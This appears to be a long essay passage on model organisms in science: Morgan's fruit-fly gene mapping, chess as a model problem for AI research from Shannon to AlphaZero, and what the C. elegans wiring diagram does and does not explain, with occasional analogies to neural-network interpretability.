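The calculation is short enough to work through with invented counts. Suppose a female has one X chromosome with the mutant versions of three genes, which produce a yellow body, cut wings and vermilion (bright red) eyes, and another X with the normal versions. A son gets his only X from his mother, so his appearance shows which versions he received. A geneticist sorts 1,000 sons:

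| Appearance of the sons | Where the chromosomes swapped | Number |
|---|---|---|
| all three mutant traits, or none | no visible swap | 680 |
| yellow body only, or cut wings and vermilion eyes | between the body and wing genes | 190 |
| yellow body and cut wings, or vermilion eyes only | between the wing and eye genes | 120 |
| yellow body and vermilion eyes, or cut wings only | in both places | 10 |

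Crossing over separated the body and wing genes in 190 + 10 = 200 sons, or 20 percent, so these genes are 20 units apart. It separated the wing and eye genes in 120 + 10 = 130 sons, so these are 13 units apart. It separated the body and eye genes in 190 + 120 = 310 sons, or 31 percent. This is the largest of the three figures, so the body and eye genes must be at the ends, with the wing gene between them.

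But the two short distances add up to 33, not 31. In the last ten sons, the first swap separated the body and eye genes and the second brought them back together, so a geneticist who looked only at those two traits would miss 20 swaps. Geneticists therefore calculate long distances by adding up short ones.

The sum nearly matches the direct count, which is also evidence that genes lie in a line, since the distances would not otherwise be expected to add up. But map distances are based on how often chromosomes cross over, which happens more in some regions than in others, so they are not proportional to physical length. *Localization of the hereditary material in the germ cells* (1915) sorts dozens of mutant traits into groups that tend to be inherited together and compares these groups with the fly's four pairs of chromosomes.

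Kohler compares mapping to a breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses. Measuring the distance between two genes precisely requires counting many flies, which turns up new mutants that also need to be mapped. Each mapped gene also serves as a landmark for locating the next one. Before 1912, Morgan's group had sorted mutants by the organ they affected and written a formula for each, but they had to keep rewriting the old formulas as new mutants appeared. With a map, they could simply add another entry. Morgan wrote in 1911 that he should have "prepared for a large campaign".

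### Making and sharing the standard fly

Wild flies gave inconsistent results. Their chromosomes carried hidden lethal genes and genes that modified the traits under study, and flies from different places produced different ratios. Food, temperature and moisture also affected the results. Many biologists still doubted that genes were real, and if the expected ratios appeared only at Columbia, these skeptics had good reason to dismiss them.

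Morgan's students Sturtevant, Calvin Bridges and Hermann Muller first standardised the food, the bottles and the way they made crosses. When this was not enough, they combined pieces of chromosomes from many stocks until the flies gave clean results. Bridges did most of this work, over about a decade.

The group called results "clean" when they agreed with Mendel's theory, which looks circular. If a geneticist discards the flies that break a rule, the remaining flies cannot be strong evidence for it. But removing hidden lethal genes would not by itself make map distances add up, and Mendel had found his ratios in peas. The cleaning was a bigger problem for anyone interested in natural variation, because the group had deliberately removed much of it. Ensmenger (2011) says in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* that interest in the fly stagnated as mapping became routine,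 and revived when biologists brought wild flies back into the laboratory to study population genetics.

The group sent its stocks, including new mutants it was still working on, free of charge to any qualified researcher who asked. Recipients had to return the favour on request and tell the donor what experiments they planned. In Kohler's view, the group could easily be generous because the abundance of mutants gave it more good problems than it could ever work on. Morgan likewise wrote that "Drosophila is like the air we breathe", with enough for everyone.

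Sharing also served the group's interests. Sceptics could repeat a mapping experiment themselves, and students knew they would still have flies to work with after they left. As more laboratories used the same stocks, their results became easier to compare. Interpretability researchers get the same benefit from sharing GPT-2, a small language network. Some researchers promoted other species, but most of those species did not catch on. The biologist Julian Huxley hoped that the small crustacean *Gammarus* would become a "British drosophila".

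Many biologists nevertheless thought that Morgan's group was wrong to set aside the question of how genes build a body in order to learn how genes pass from parent to offspring. Ensmenger similarly argues that the fly's popularity helped one branch of genetics to dominate while biologists neglected embryology.

### What carried over from the fly

Embryologists returned to the fly, especially from the 1970s, when biologists used its genetic maps and mutant stocks to find genes that control development and behaviour. Three of their best-known discoveries differ greatly in representational scope.

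The Hox genes give each region of the body its identity. Bridges saw one of their effects in 1915, in a fly whose balancing organs, two small stumps behind the wings, had partly turned into a second pair of wings. In 1984, researchers found that these genes share a very similar stretch of DNA, and they used it to find related genes in other species, including mice and people. In both flies and mice, the order of the genes along the chromosome largely matches the order of the body regions they affect. When biologists switched on a mouse Hox gene throughout fly embryos, parts of the head developed like thorax, much as they do when the corresponding fly gene is active in the wrong place.

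The gene *period* is part of the fly's daily clock. Flies tend to emerge from their pupal cases around dawn, and keep a cycle of about 24 hours even in constant darkness. *Clock Mutants of Drosophila melanogaster* (1971) describes how Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer treated flies with a chemical that causes mutations and looked for lines that emerged at the wrong times. One line had a 19-hour cycle, one had a 28-hour cycle and one had no rhythm at all. Using crosses, they mapped all three mutations to the same small region of the X chromosome, which suggested that a single gene controlled the timing.

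Later researchers worked out how it does so. Cells make the period protein, which builds up over several hours, enters the nucleus and shuts off its own gene. As the protein breaks down, the gene switches on again. Mammals have three *period* genes in a similar loop, and some people with a mutation in one of them fall asleep and wake several hours early.

But not every protein in the fly's clock does the same job in people and other mammals. Flies use a protein called cryptochrome mainly to detect light and reset the clock, whereas in mammals the related proteins help the period proteins shut genes off.

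The third gene, *bicoid*, is a textbook example of how an embryo gets its head and tail in the right places. The mother deposits RNA copies of the gene at the front of the egg. The embryo uses them to make a protein that spreads backwards, becoming less concentrated towards the tail. Different genes switch on at different concentrations, which determines where the head and thorax form. If the mother has no working copy of *bicoid*, her embryos develop neither a head nor a thorax.

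Beetles, bees and most other insects have no *bicoid* gene, which evolved among the flies from a duplicated Hox gene. In the wasp *Nasonia*, the mother also marks the front of the egg with RNA, but the RNA comes from a different gene, *orthodenticle*. The fly is therefore a fair guide to how the wasp marks the front end, but a poor guide to which gene it uses.

Nobody could have sorted these genes into general and local ones by studying the fly alone, because disabling *bicoid* has as drastic an effect as disabling a Hox gene, arguably more so. Similarly, the size of an intervention's effect on one network's behaviour is no evidence that another network contains the same circuit.

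### Whether fast species give a biased picture

Jessica Bolker argued in *Model systems in developmental biology* (1995) that biologists' choice of species biases what they learn about development. Her argument depends on how biologists pick species, because a small sample is not necessarily biased. They want embryos that develop quickly and in much the same way every time. These qualities tend to go with others, such as development that the environment hardly affects. The species they favour therefore differ from most animals in the same ways, and adding another fast-developing species does little to correct the bias.

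In many turtles, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes a male or a female. A biologist who works only with species chosen for their steadiness in the laboratory would probably miss such effects, and could easily conclude that genes determine almost everything about an embryo.

*Bicoid* may be another example. A fly embryo forms its segments almost all at once and hatches after about a day, while many other insects form the front segments first and add the rest one after another. A gradient that covers much of the egg suits the fly's method. The speed that attracted geneticists to the fly may therefore be connected to the part of its development that does not generalise. The link is tentative, because some insects without *bicoid* also form their segments at about the same time.

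One reply to Bolker is that biologists can discover the bias by comparing species, as they did with *bicoid*. Flores-Santin and Burggren (2021), in *Beyond the Chicken*, recommend doing this regularly. The chicken is the usual bird in studies of development, although breeders have changed it so much that no wild type remains. The nerve that slows the heart becomes continuously active earlier in emu embryos than in chicken embryos, but the emu heart starts slowing in response to low oxygen later than the chicken heart does. Flores-Santin and Burggren ask which is the representative bird, or whether there is one. Comparing two species cannot answer that, because either could be the exception.

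The reply works only if the comparison includes the right species, and biologists tend to choose the second species for convenience too. The flour beetle, a common choice for comparison with the fly, is also small and quick to breed. Comparing the two can reveal that *bicoid* is local, but it is unlikely to correct a bias that both species share. Biologists could correct Bolker's bias by including some animals that develop slowly or respond strongly to their surroundings, but laboratories avoid these animals because they are inconvenient.

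### Why AI researchers chose chess

The Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of AI in the mid-1960s, when he had to justify using his institute's expensive computer to play it. Physicists complained that he was wasting their computer time, and he eventually lost his post as director. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, helped spread the phrase. In *The Fruitfly on the Fly*, McCarthy (1989) imagined someone telling Morgan in 1910 to study elephants because they are more useful than flies. Morgan could have answered that thousands of flies fit in a bottle.

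Claude Shannon, who published the first article on programming a computer to play chess in 1950, had already given similar reasons: the rules and the goal are precise, and the game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Ensmenger thinks these reasons are insufficient because games such as checkers and Go shared many of the same virtues. Chess also had a notation for recording games, a large library of past matches, numerical player ratings and a tournament circuit, and mathematicians and programmers often played it already. Most of these advantages made chess easier to work on, much as low cost did for the fly.

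Researchers had less to say about how chess would generalise. Many took skill at chess as a sign of general intelligence. Herbert Simon, an economist who also worked on AI, thought that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1958, he and Allen Newell set a stricter standard, that a program should make good moves for the right reasons. Someone would have to compare how the program chose its moves with how people choose theirs, because a win alone would not meet that standard.

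### How a program searches

A perfect program could follow every possible line of play to the end and work backwards. But a typical game has 84 turns, with about 38 legal moves in each position, which gives more than 10¹³⁰ lines. Real programs therefore stop after a certain number of turns and score the positions they reach, for example by counting one point for a pawn and nine for a queen. Positive scores favour White and negative ones favour Black.

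The minimax algorithm uses these scores to choose a move. Suppose White is considering moves A and B, and Black has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to scores of +3 and −2, and the replies to B lead to +1 and 0. Black will choose the lower score each time, so A is worth −2 and B is worth 0. White should play B, even though A can lead to the highest score.

A refinement called alpha–beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. If the program examines B first, it has established that White can get at least 0. When it then finds the −2 reply to A, it can ignore Black's other reply, because A can no longer be better than B.

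Shannon distinguished two ways to keep the search manageable. A program can examine every move to a limited depth, or it can pick out a few promising moves and search those more deeply, as strong human players do. He preferred the second approach but gave a detailed method only for the first, which he expected to be slow and weak. The first approach worked well, partly because faster computers could search deeper without new ideas from programmers. After Chess 4.0, a program that used it, won computer championships in the early 1970s, most researchers gave up on selective search. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

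### Racing flies

The following month, McCarthy complained in *AI as Sport* (1997), a review in *Science*, that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years after 1910 "breeding racing Drosophila". He wrote that there would be some science, but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

McCarthy listed human methods that programmers had dropped or never developed. Early programs discarded unpromising moves, and one Soviet program rejected a move if a similar move had failed in a similar position. By 1997 the leading programs relied on speed instead, and could reject the same bad move millions of times in one search. People also divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and then consider how the parts interact. McCarthy predicted that on a board 32 squares wide, human players would do almost as well as on a normal board, while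 the programs of the time would not be able to search deeply. Such a board would test how far the programs' skill extends, though he offered it only as a thought experiment.

Ensmenger blames minimax and the tournaments more than chess itself. Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and one version fit in 1,024 bytes of memory. Programmers could adjust the scoring and see at the next tournament whether the change helped. Ratings gave AI researchers clear progress to show in the 1970s, when a critical British report had led to funding cuts. In 1980, the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a world champion. Researchers who wanted to imitate human thought had to accept losing to programs that did not, so the tournaments gradually stopped being about how people think.

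Competition also affected what people published. In 1989, McCarthy described the computer-chess community as mostly sportsmen and businessmen, who had little reason to explain their methods in scientific papers. IBM took Deep Blue apart after the match and, Ensmenger reports, never explained how it worked to researchers' satisfaction. Kohler found that secrecy was also common in biology when only one laboratory could win a race, such as the search for a new vitamin. But secrecy cannot fully explain the difference between computer chess and fly genetics, because many amateur chess programmers shared their code freely. They shared improvements to a method that was good at winning, whereas Morgan's group had shared flies with people who wanted to find out how heredity works.

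### What chess produced anyway

Some researchers used chess as Kronrod's slogan suggests. For her 1968 thesis, Barbara Huberman (later Liskov) studied how chess books teach certain endgames. The books do not give a complete procedure, so she wrote a program that tested whether one position was better than another. It then looked for a move that would lead to a better position whatever the opponent did. *AI as Sport* praises this work because people often reason by such comparisons, and notes that a history of tournament chess had left it out.

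McCarthy gave another example, an endgame in which White's king has to walk around a wall of pawns to capture one of them. Programs at the 1989 world championship solved it by search in three to twenty seconds. A person sees that Black's king must stay within eight squares to stop a white pawn from becoming a queen, and that its exact moves within those squares hardly matter during the first part of the White king's walk. McCarthy wanted a mathematical theory of how such a plan relates to the full tree of moves. He also considered adding pawns to the board, where one extra pair makes the position a draw. Changing the position helps to show what the plan depends on, which a tournament result does not.

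Psychologists also learned a good deal from chess. Simon and William Chase found in 1973 that strong players who glance at a position from a real game can reproduce it far better than beginners, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. This suggested that experts recognise familiar patterns and do not simply have better memories. Ensmenger mentions nearly a thousand citations of their work, although he mainly argues that computer chess produced little fundamental theory.

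Deep Blue's victory also showed that a machine can play chess at the highest level without choosing moves as people do, though this was not the kind of insight Simon had hoped for. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had once believed that chess required thought, compared it to flying without flapping wings. Good play is therefore weak evidence about how a player chooses moves, so researchers have to examine the mechanism separately.

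Ensmenger's judgement that computer chess had "no such second act" as the fly enjoyed in population genetics is now out of date. In 2017, the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and its search concentrates on those moves. AlphaZero beat a leading conventional program while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Its search is much closer to the selective search that Shannon preferred. After the 2018 world championship, Kasparov wrote that the dominance of machines had not ended the role of chess "as a laboratory of cognition".

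AlphaZero does not fully vindicate chess as a model system, because DeepMind had developed the approach for Go. A position in Go can offer up to 361 moves, too many for a program to search them all to any great depth, and McCarthy's *AI as Sport* had argued in 1997 that programmers would need other methods. He was right about that, but he also thought that a Go program would have to divide the board into parts, and nobody programmed AlphaZero to do so. Finding out whether its network learned to do something similar would require studying its internal computations as well as its results in Go.

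## The worm C. elegans and its complete wiring diagram

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent worm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, began working on it in the 1960s because he wanted an animal with a nervous system that biologists could map completely. His group published the map in 1986. The map has guided research on the worm ever since, but biologists still cannot predict from it alone how a signal will travel through the worm's head.

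### How Brenner chose

In the early 1960s, Brenner thought biologists had solved most of the classic problems of molecular biology, such as how cells copy and read DNA, or soon would. He wanted to move on to development and the nervous system. In a June 1963 letter to the head of his institute, reproduced in the Hobert Lab's online archive *Worm History*, he argued that molecular biologists had succeeded partly because they had phages, viruses that infect bacteria. Phages copy and use their genes much as higher organisms do but are far easier to handle. Biologists studying development had no comparable system.

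In his June letter, Brenner suggested single-celled ciliates for studying cell division and insects for the nervous system, but didn't mention worms. He said he would like to "tame a small metazoan organism", meaning a small many-celled animal. By October he wanted an animal that had a short life cycle, was easy to grow, was small enough to handle in large numbers, suited genetic analysis, and had so few cells that biologists could trace the origin of each one. His first candidate was *C. briggsae*, a close relative of *C. elegans*. He proposed to work out how development happens in the simplest suitable animal and then test whether the results applied to higher forms of life. Green and colleagues interpret Krogh's principle in a similar way.

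*The natural history of Caenorhabditis elegans research* (Ankeny, 2001) describes how Brenner searched zoology textbooks for candidates. He considered several single-celled organisms, including the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, but he wanted an animal that was representative of many-celled life and that he could study at several levels at once. The slime mould has no nervous system, and the fruit fly's, with about 100,000 neurons, was much too large to map.

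The need for a complete wiring diagram restricted the choice of animal most. Synapses are too small to see with a light microscope, and an electron microscope can view only a tiny area at a time, so the animal could not be much longer than a millimetre. Emmons (2015) recounts in *The beginning of connectomics* that Brenner collected small invertebrates, some from local ponds, and gave them to the microscopist Nichol Thomson to slice and photograph. Thomson's first images of *C. elegans* were poor; the specimen had been a dauer, a larva with an impenetrable skin. Brenner liked the worm's other qualities enough to ask for a second attempt, which succeeded.

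At about the same time as Brenner, Seymour Benzer chose the fruit fly for studying genes and behaviour. Geneticists already knew a great deal about it, and he saw it as a compromise between bacteria and people in size, number of neurons and generation time. Brenner chose the worm, giving up half a century of fly genetics for a nervous system he could describe in full. Both projects succeeded, so it's hard to say that either man chose wrongly.

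### A worm that breeds itself true

In *The Genetics of Caenorhabditis elegans* (1974), Brenner asked how genes specify a structure as complicated as a nervous system. He separated the question of how genes build the nervous system from the question of how it produces behaviour. A biologist who found a mutant that moved badly would need to know the normal wiring to tell what the mutation had changed.

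Most *C. elegans* are hermaphrodites that fertilise themselves, which makes mutations easy to find. Brenner soaked worms in a chemical that damages DNA. A worm in the next generation with one damaged copy of a gene usually looked normal, because most mutations have no visible effect while the other copy works. When that worm fertilised itself, about a quarter of its offspring inherited two damaged copies and showed the defect. Brenner could also use the rare males to cross one line with another. In 1974 he described about 300 mutants and assigned them to about 100 genes, 77 of which affected movement.

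A worm that can barely move can still reproduce, because it needs no mate and the laboratory supplies its food. This let Brenner keep mutants with severe nervous system defects that would quickly die out in most other species.

Self-fertilisation also makes a strain uniform without any effort from the breeder. If a worm has two different versions of a gene, on average only half its offspring will too, and the proportion halves again in each generation. After ten generations, only about one worm in a thousand still has both versions. Bridges had needed about a decade to standardise the fruit fly, but Ankeny points out that Brenner got most of his standardisation by choosing a species that hardly varied.

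### Tracing every neuron

White, Southgate and colleagues worked out the worm's wiring from electron microscope images of consecutive slices and published it in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1986). John White first wrote software to do the tracing, but it never worked well enough on a room-sized computer with only 64 kilobytes of memory. He and Eileen Southgate, a technician who liked puzzles, did most of the tracing by hand.

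1. Thomson cut a worm into a long, unbroken series of extremely thin slices and photographed them.
2. Southgate printed the images on sheets measuring 12 by 16 inches. Ankeny puts the total at 8,000 prints.
3. On each print, the tracers wrote a coloured number on the cross-section of every nerve fibre, using the same number for the same neuron from one slice to the next.
4. When two numbered tracks merged, they belonged to branches of one neuron, so the tracers erased one set of numbers and replaced it with the other.
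5. They marked each synapse and listed which neurons it joined.

Mapping the wiring took 15 years. The hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and the map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next. It also shows about 600 gap junctions, which are channels that carry current directly between cells, and about 2,000 connections from neurons to muscles.

None of the series covered a whole worm, so the map is a composite of several animals. White and Southgate could join the pieces because neurons in the overlapping regions had nearly the same positions and connections in every worm. The same procedure would fail in an animal whose neurons differed more between individuals.

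The map also had errors and gaps. According to OpenWorm's online guide to the data, *White et al. 1986*, a tracer following a long bundle of similar fibres can slip from one to its neighbour. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) describes a major gap in the map of the nerve cord along the worm's belly, which earlier researchers had filled by assuming that a few traced neurons were typical of the others. In *The posterior nervous system of the nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (1991), Hall and Russell traced the 40 neurons of the tail in two more worms and compared them with the 1986 animal. All three worms were genetically identical, so the comparison could reveal differences between individuals but not between strains.

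### What the map explained

Some neurons looked as if they could do only one job. In the nerve cord, one set of motor neurons appeared suited to driving the worm forward and another, with the opposite orientation, to driving it backward. A third set connected to the muscles so that it would relax one side of the body while the other contracted, helping the worm bend. White and his colleagues tested this by killing each type of neuron with a laser and watching how the worm moved, and the results agreed with the map.

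Biologists studying *C. elegans* could not yet record from its tiny neurons, so others turned to *Ascaris*, a related worm that lives in the intestines of pigs and grows to about ten centimetres. Its motor neurons clearly correspond to those of *C. elegans* but are much larger, and recordings confirmed that they drive the muscles of the body wall. *Ascaris* served as a Krogh organism, chosen because it allowed an experiment that was not yet possible in *C. elegans*.

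Explaining the worm's response to touch was another early success. The worm backs away when a biologist strokes its head with an eyebrow hair, and speeds up when the hair touches its tail. The map suggested which neurons might detect the touch and which might pass the signal on. Martin Chalfie, John Sulston and their colleagues then killed the candidates one type at a time to find out which were necessary for the response.

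Bargmann and Marder (2013), in *From the connectome to brain function*, use the same experiments to show the map's limits. They compare all the synapses made by the touch neurons with the few that link them to the neuron needed for the response:

| Where the touch falls | Synapses made by the touch neurons | Necessary partner | Synapses with that partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 58 | AVD | 2 gap junctions |
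| Tail | 31, with 11 classes of neuron | PVC | 2 gap junctions and 2 chemical synapses |

Bargmann and Marder report that in every worm circuit researchers had worked out, the most numerous connections were not the ones that mattered most. They also say that early guesses about how information flows through the wiring diagram were largely wrong. By 2013, biologists had found a function for more than 60 percent of the worm's neuron types, but they did not know what most of the connections did.

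The other synapses may still be useful. Killing a neuron shows only whether one behaviour needs it under one set of conditions, and a connection that makes no difference to the response to touch may matter for feeding or laying eggs. But the map does not show which connections matter for which behaviour, so biologists still have to find out by experiment.

### What the map leaves out

Bargmann and Marder give several reasons why biologists cannot work out behaviour from wiring alone. The most basic is that an image of a chemical synapse usually doesn't reveal whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, because that depends on the receptors on the receiving cell. The map also doesn't show how strong a synapse is or how quickly it acts. Interpretability researchers with full access to a network, by contrast, can read the sign and size of every weight.

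The neurons also have electrical properties of their own. In one experiment, researchers used a computer to create artificial inhibitory synapses between two crab neurons that are not normally connected. The cells began to fire in turn. Changing either the strength of the synapses or a single current in the cells greatly changed the rhythm, although the wiring stayed the same.

Circuits also share neurons. The sensory neuron ADL responds to a pheromone, a chemical that other worms release. Its chemical synapses lead the worm to avoid the pheromone, but its gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. The wiring diagram includes both sets of connections, so it allows two opposite behaviours. In the crab ganglion that controls the stomach, some neurons switch between a fast rhythm and a slow one, so biologists cannot draw a fixed boundary between the circuits that produce them.

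Neuromodulators help determine which of these circuits is active. They change how neurons respond for seconds to hours, and include serotonin, dopamine and small proteins called neuropeptides, of which the worm has more than 100. Neuromodulators can spread well beyond the synapse where a neuron releases them, so an electron microscope cannot show which cells they will reach. In the crab's stomach ganglion, neuromodulators affect every neuron and every synapse, and a connection that is silent under one mixture may become strong under another.

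The wiring diagram's limits would not have surprised Brenner much. He had written in the early 1970s that behaviour is "very remote from the elementary actions of genes", and he thought biologists would need the wiring as well as mutants. Most of the experiments that revealed the diagram's limits still depended on it, because Chalfie and Sulston used it to choose which cells to kill.

Researchers have since also tried to map the chemical signals. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) adds a second set of possible connections, linking the neurons that make each modulator to those that have receptors for it. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) extends the approach with laboratory tests of which peptides activate which receptors. The resulting network is dense, and biologists had rarely studied several of its most connected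 neurons. These maps show where a signal could act, but a neuron with the right receptor may never receive enough of the peptide to respond.

### Stimulating neurons one at a time

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons became active under purple light and glowed more brightly when their calcium level rose, which is a sign of activity. Other coloured proteins helped them tell the neurons apart. They held each worm still under a microscope, aimed light at a single neuron for a third or half of a second, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. They moved to another neuron, usually chosen at random, every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes.

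The researchers combined results from 113 worms to measure 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. They counted a pair as functionally connected only if the second neuron responded consistently when they stimulated the first. About 6 percent of the measured pairs (1,310) passed this strict test. The researchers used a separate test to identify pairs that were reliably unconnected, and left the rest undecided. Of the functional connections, 11 percent were inhibitory, which is probably an underestimate because inhibition is visible only in a neuron that is already active.

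A functional connection in the atlas need not be a direct synapse, since the signal may pass through other neurons. Functionally connected neurons were on average 2.1 steps apart on the wiring diagram. To account for these indirect paths, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole wiring diagram instead of just checking their results against a list of synapses. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and guessed its sign from data on gene activity. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the responses with those of the real worms.

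The wiring did contain useful information. Neurons with a direct synapse between them were more likely to be functionally connected, although many such pairs reliably showed no functional connection in the atlas. Pairs with large simulated responses tended to have larger real ones, but the simulation predicted the size of the responses poorly. On Randi and colleagues' measure, where perfect agreement scores 1, the simulation scored below 0, which is worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

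One possible explanation was that the simulation had the right connections but the wrong strengths and signs. Randi and colleagues tested this by adjusting the strengths and signs to fit their measurements as well as possible, without adding connections. Agreement improved but was still poor.

They next tested whether signals were travelling outside the synapses by measuring 18 worms with a mutation in *unc-31*, a gene that neurons need to release neuropeptides and some other modulators. The wiring diagram predicted the responses of these mutants somewhat better than those of normal worms, as one would expect if the mutation removed signals that the diagram could not show.

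The neuron RID is a clearer example. It has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron, URX, ADL and AWB, would not respond to it. In normal worms all three responded strongly, and in the mutants the responses were weaker or absent. RID makes peptides that these neurons have receptors for. A wider search found 53 pairs of neurons that were connected in normal worms and reliably unconnected in the mutants, so they probably communicate only by such signals. Several of these pairs included AVD, which the worm needs to back away from a touch on the head. AVD was already known to be a hub from the peptide maps.

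Biologists had mostly thought of neuropeptides as slow signals that adjust how excitable a neuron is. In the atlas, some of them seemed to act within a second, about as quickly as ordinary transmitters. Peptides have to drift from one cell to another, which takes little time in a worm a millimetre long. Randi and colleagues suggest that these signals may be slower or weaker in the larger brains of mammals. The small size that let Brenner's group map the worm may therefore also have made the map less complete than a similar map of a mouse would be.

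The comparison with the wiring diagram depends partly on the simulation, which relies on assumptions about how fast neurons respond and how their inputs combine. If those assumptions are wrong, some of the disagreement comes from the simulation. The results for RID and for the pairs that are directly wired but functionally unconnected don't depend on the simulation. The engineered worms were also unusually slow, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for normal worms, and they could barely move during the recordings. Responses varied from one trial to the next, perhaps because the worm's internal state changed.

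The measured connections were better than the wiring at predicting which neurons become active together in an unstimulated worm. The activity recordings came from different worms, which makes the test fairer. But the prediction worked best when Randi and colleagues drove the simulated activity from a set of six neurons chosen to give the best fit.

Later work has combined wiring with recordings. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a simulation of a core group of neurons that control whether the worm crawls forward or backward. The researchers stimulated the simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with the corresponding part of the atlas. Without stimulation, the forward neurons settled at higher activity than the backward ones, so the simulated worm is biased towards moving forward. A small group is easier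 to simulate than all the neurons in the head, but the simulation must treat signals from the rest of the brain as outside input or ignore them.

Another approach is to follow a single modulator. According to the Picower Institute, Steven Flavell's group at MIT mapped which neurons have each of the worm's six serotonin receptors and used the map to predict how a release of serotonin changes activity across the brain. The group had found earlier that when a hungry worm reaches food, a neuron called NSM releases serotonin, which inhibits the neurons that drive movement and makes the worm stop to eat.

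### A worm oddity that turned out to be general

While other biologists were mapping the worm's neurons, John Sulston and his colleagues traced every cell of the adult back to the fertilised egg. They found that the cells divide in almost the same pattern in every worm. Studying mutants that broke this pattern led to one of the most general discoveries made in the animal.

Worms with a defective *lin-4* gene repeat steps that belong to the first larval stage and never finish developing normally. Mutations that disable another gene, *lin-14*, make worms skip those steps. Victor Ambros and Gary Ruvkun worked on these mutants in the same laboratory and then studied one gene each. In 1993, Ambros's group reported that *lin-4* makes a piece of RNA about 22 letters long rather than a protein. Ruvkun's group studied the messenger RNA of *lin-14*, the copy of the gene that a cell reads to make the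 protein. Several stretches near its end match the short RNA well enough for the two to stick together. When they do, the cell makes less of the lin-14 protein, and the worm moves on to the next stage.

Nobody knew of a gene like *lin-4* in another animal, and many biologists guessed that the mechanism was peculiar to worms, which was reasonable but had very little evidence behind it. In 2000, Ruvkun's group found a second short RNA, from a gene called *let-7*, which acts later in the worm's development. This time they looked for the same sequence in other organisms and found it in people, flies, fish, sea urchins and molluscs, though not in yeast, plants or jellyfish. Within about a year, three groups had reported dozens more of these microRNAs in worms, flies and human cells. *Lin-4* also turned out to have relatives in flies and mammals. Biologists now know of hundreds of microRNAs in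 people, and many help control development or play a part in cancer. Ambros and Ruvkun received the Nobel Prize in 2024.

The *let-7* result came from the most direct of the three methods Levy and Currie describe, which is to look for the same thing in the target species. The comparison was easy because biologists had already sequenced much of the DNA of other animals, and because the sequence of *let-7* has hardly changed in hundreds of millions of years. The sequence of *lin-4* has changed more, which made its relatives harder to recognise. If Ambros and Ruvkun had found only *lin-4*, biologists might have gone on thinking for several more years that the mechanism was peculiar to worms.

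People often cite microRNAs as a reason to study simple animals. Yang and Du (2025), in *Reaffirming the value of model organisms in training scientific minds*, list them among the discoveries from such research and worry that funders are losing interest. They project that worm research's share of the main research grants from the US National Institutes of Health will be 44 percent lower in 2025 than at its peak since 2000.

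The argument is weaker than it looks, because people remember the oddities that proved general and forget the others. The worm's fixed pattern of cell division did not prove general. It made the worm excellent for tracing cells, but in mice and people the fate of an early cell depends much more on its neighbours. Sulston found some of this dependence in the worm too. When he killed cells with a laser, most surviving neighbours developed as usual, but a few changed their fate. Worms and mammals both use ancestry and signals from neighbours, but in very different proportions.

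### How the laboratory changed the worm

Nearly all the worms in this research descend from one strain, called N2. Its ancestors came from mushroom compost near Bristol in 1951 and lived in laboratories for years before Brenner received a culture from the American biologist Ellsworth Dougherty. Brenner picked out a single hermaphrodite and founded the N2 stocks from its offspring. Sulston later discovered how to store worms in liquid nitrogen and thaw them alive. Freezing stops a strain from evolving, but by then the Bristol worms had bred in laboratories for well over a hundred generations.

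N2 worms spread out over a patch of bacteria and feed alone, while many other strains gather at the edge and feed in clumps. In 1998, Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann traced the difference to one gene, *npr-1*, which encodes a neuropeptide receptor. The N2 version of the receptor differs from the other by one amino acid. Both versions appeared in strains supposedly collected in the wild, so the finding looked like a rare case of natural variation in a single gene changing an animal's social behaviour.

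Later work connected the clumping with oxygen. Worms with the other version avoid the level of oxygen in ordinary air, even when on food. They collect where bacteria grow thickly and where worms crowd together, because oxygen is lower there. N2 worms react much less strongly to oxygen while feeding. The receptor acts on RMG, a neuron joined by gap junctions to several sensory neurons that promote clumping, including ADL. Bargmann and Marder describe how the receptor effectively silences this circuit while leaving the chemical synapses of the same sensory neurons working. The N2 version is more active, so it keeps the circuit quieter.

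In 2009, Patrick McGrath, Bargmann and their colleagues showed that the N2 version had arisen in the laboratory. A sister line, descended from the same Bristol worms but grown separately, still has the wild version. The few supposedly wild strains with the N2 version were so similar to N2 in the rest of their DNA that they were probably contaminated or mislabelled stocks. The same study found that N2 had acquired a change in a second gene, *glb-5*, which also affects how worms respond to oxygen.

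De Bono and Bargmann were right about what *npr-1* does, but wrong to treat the solitary worm as one of two natural types. It was a product of life in laboratory culture. In 2014, Erik Andersen and his colleagues found that the same gene also underlies differences between N2 and a wild strain in body size, number of offspring and resistance to a bacterial infection. They suggested that worms that crowd at the edge of the food may be slightly starved. If so, a biologist who compares the two strains to find genes for body size may instead find a gene that affects where worms prefer to eat.

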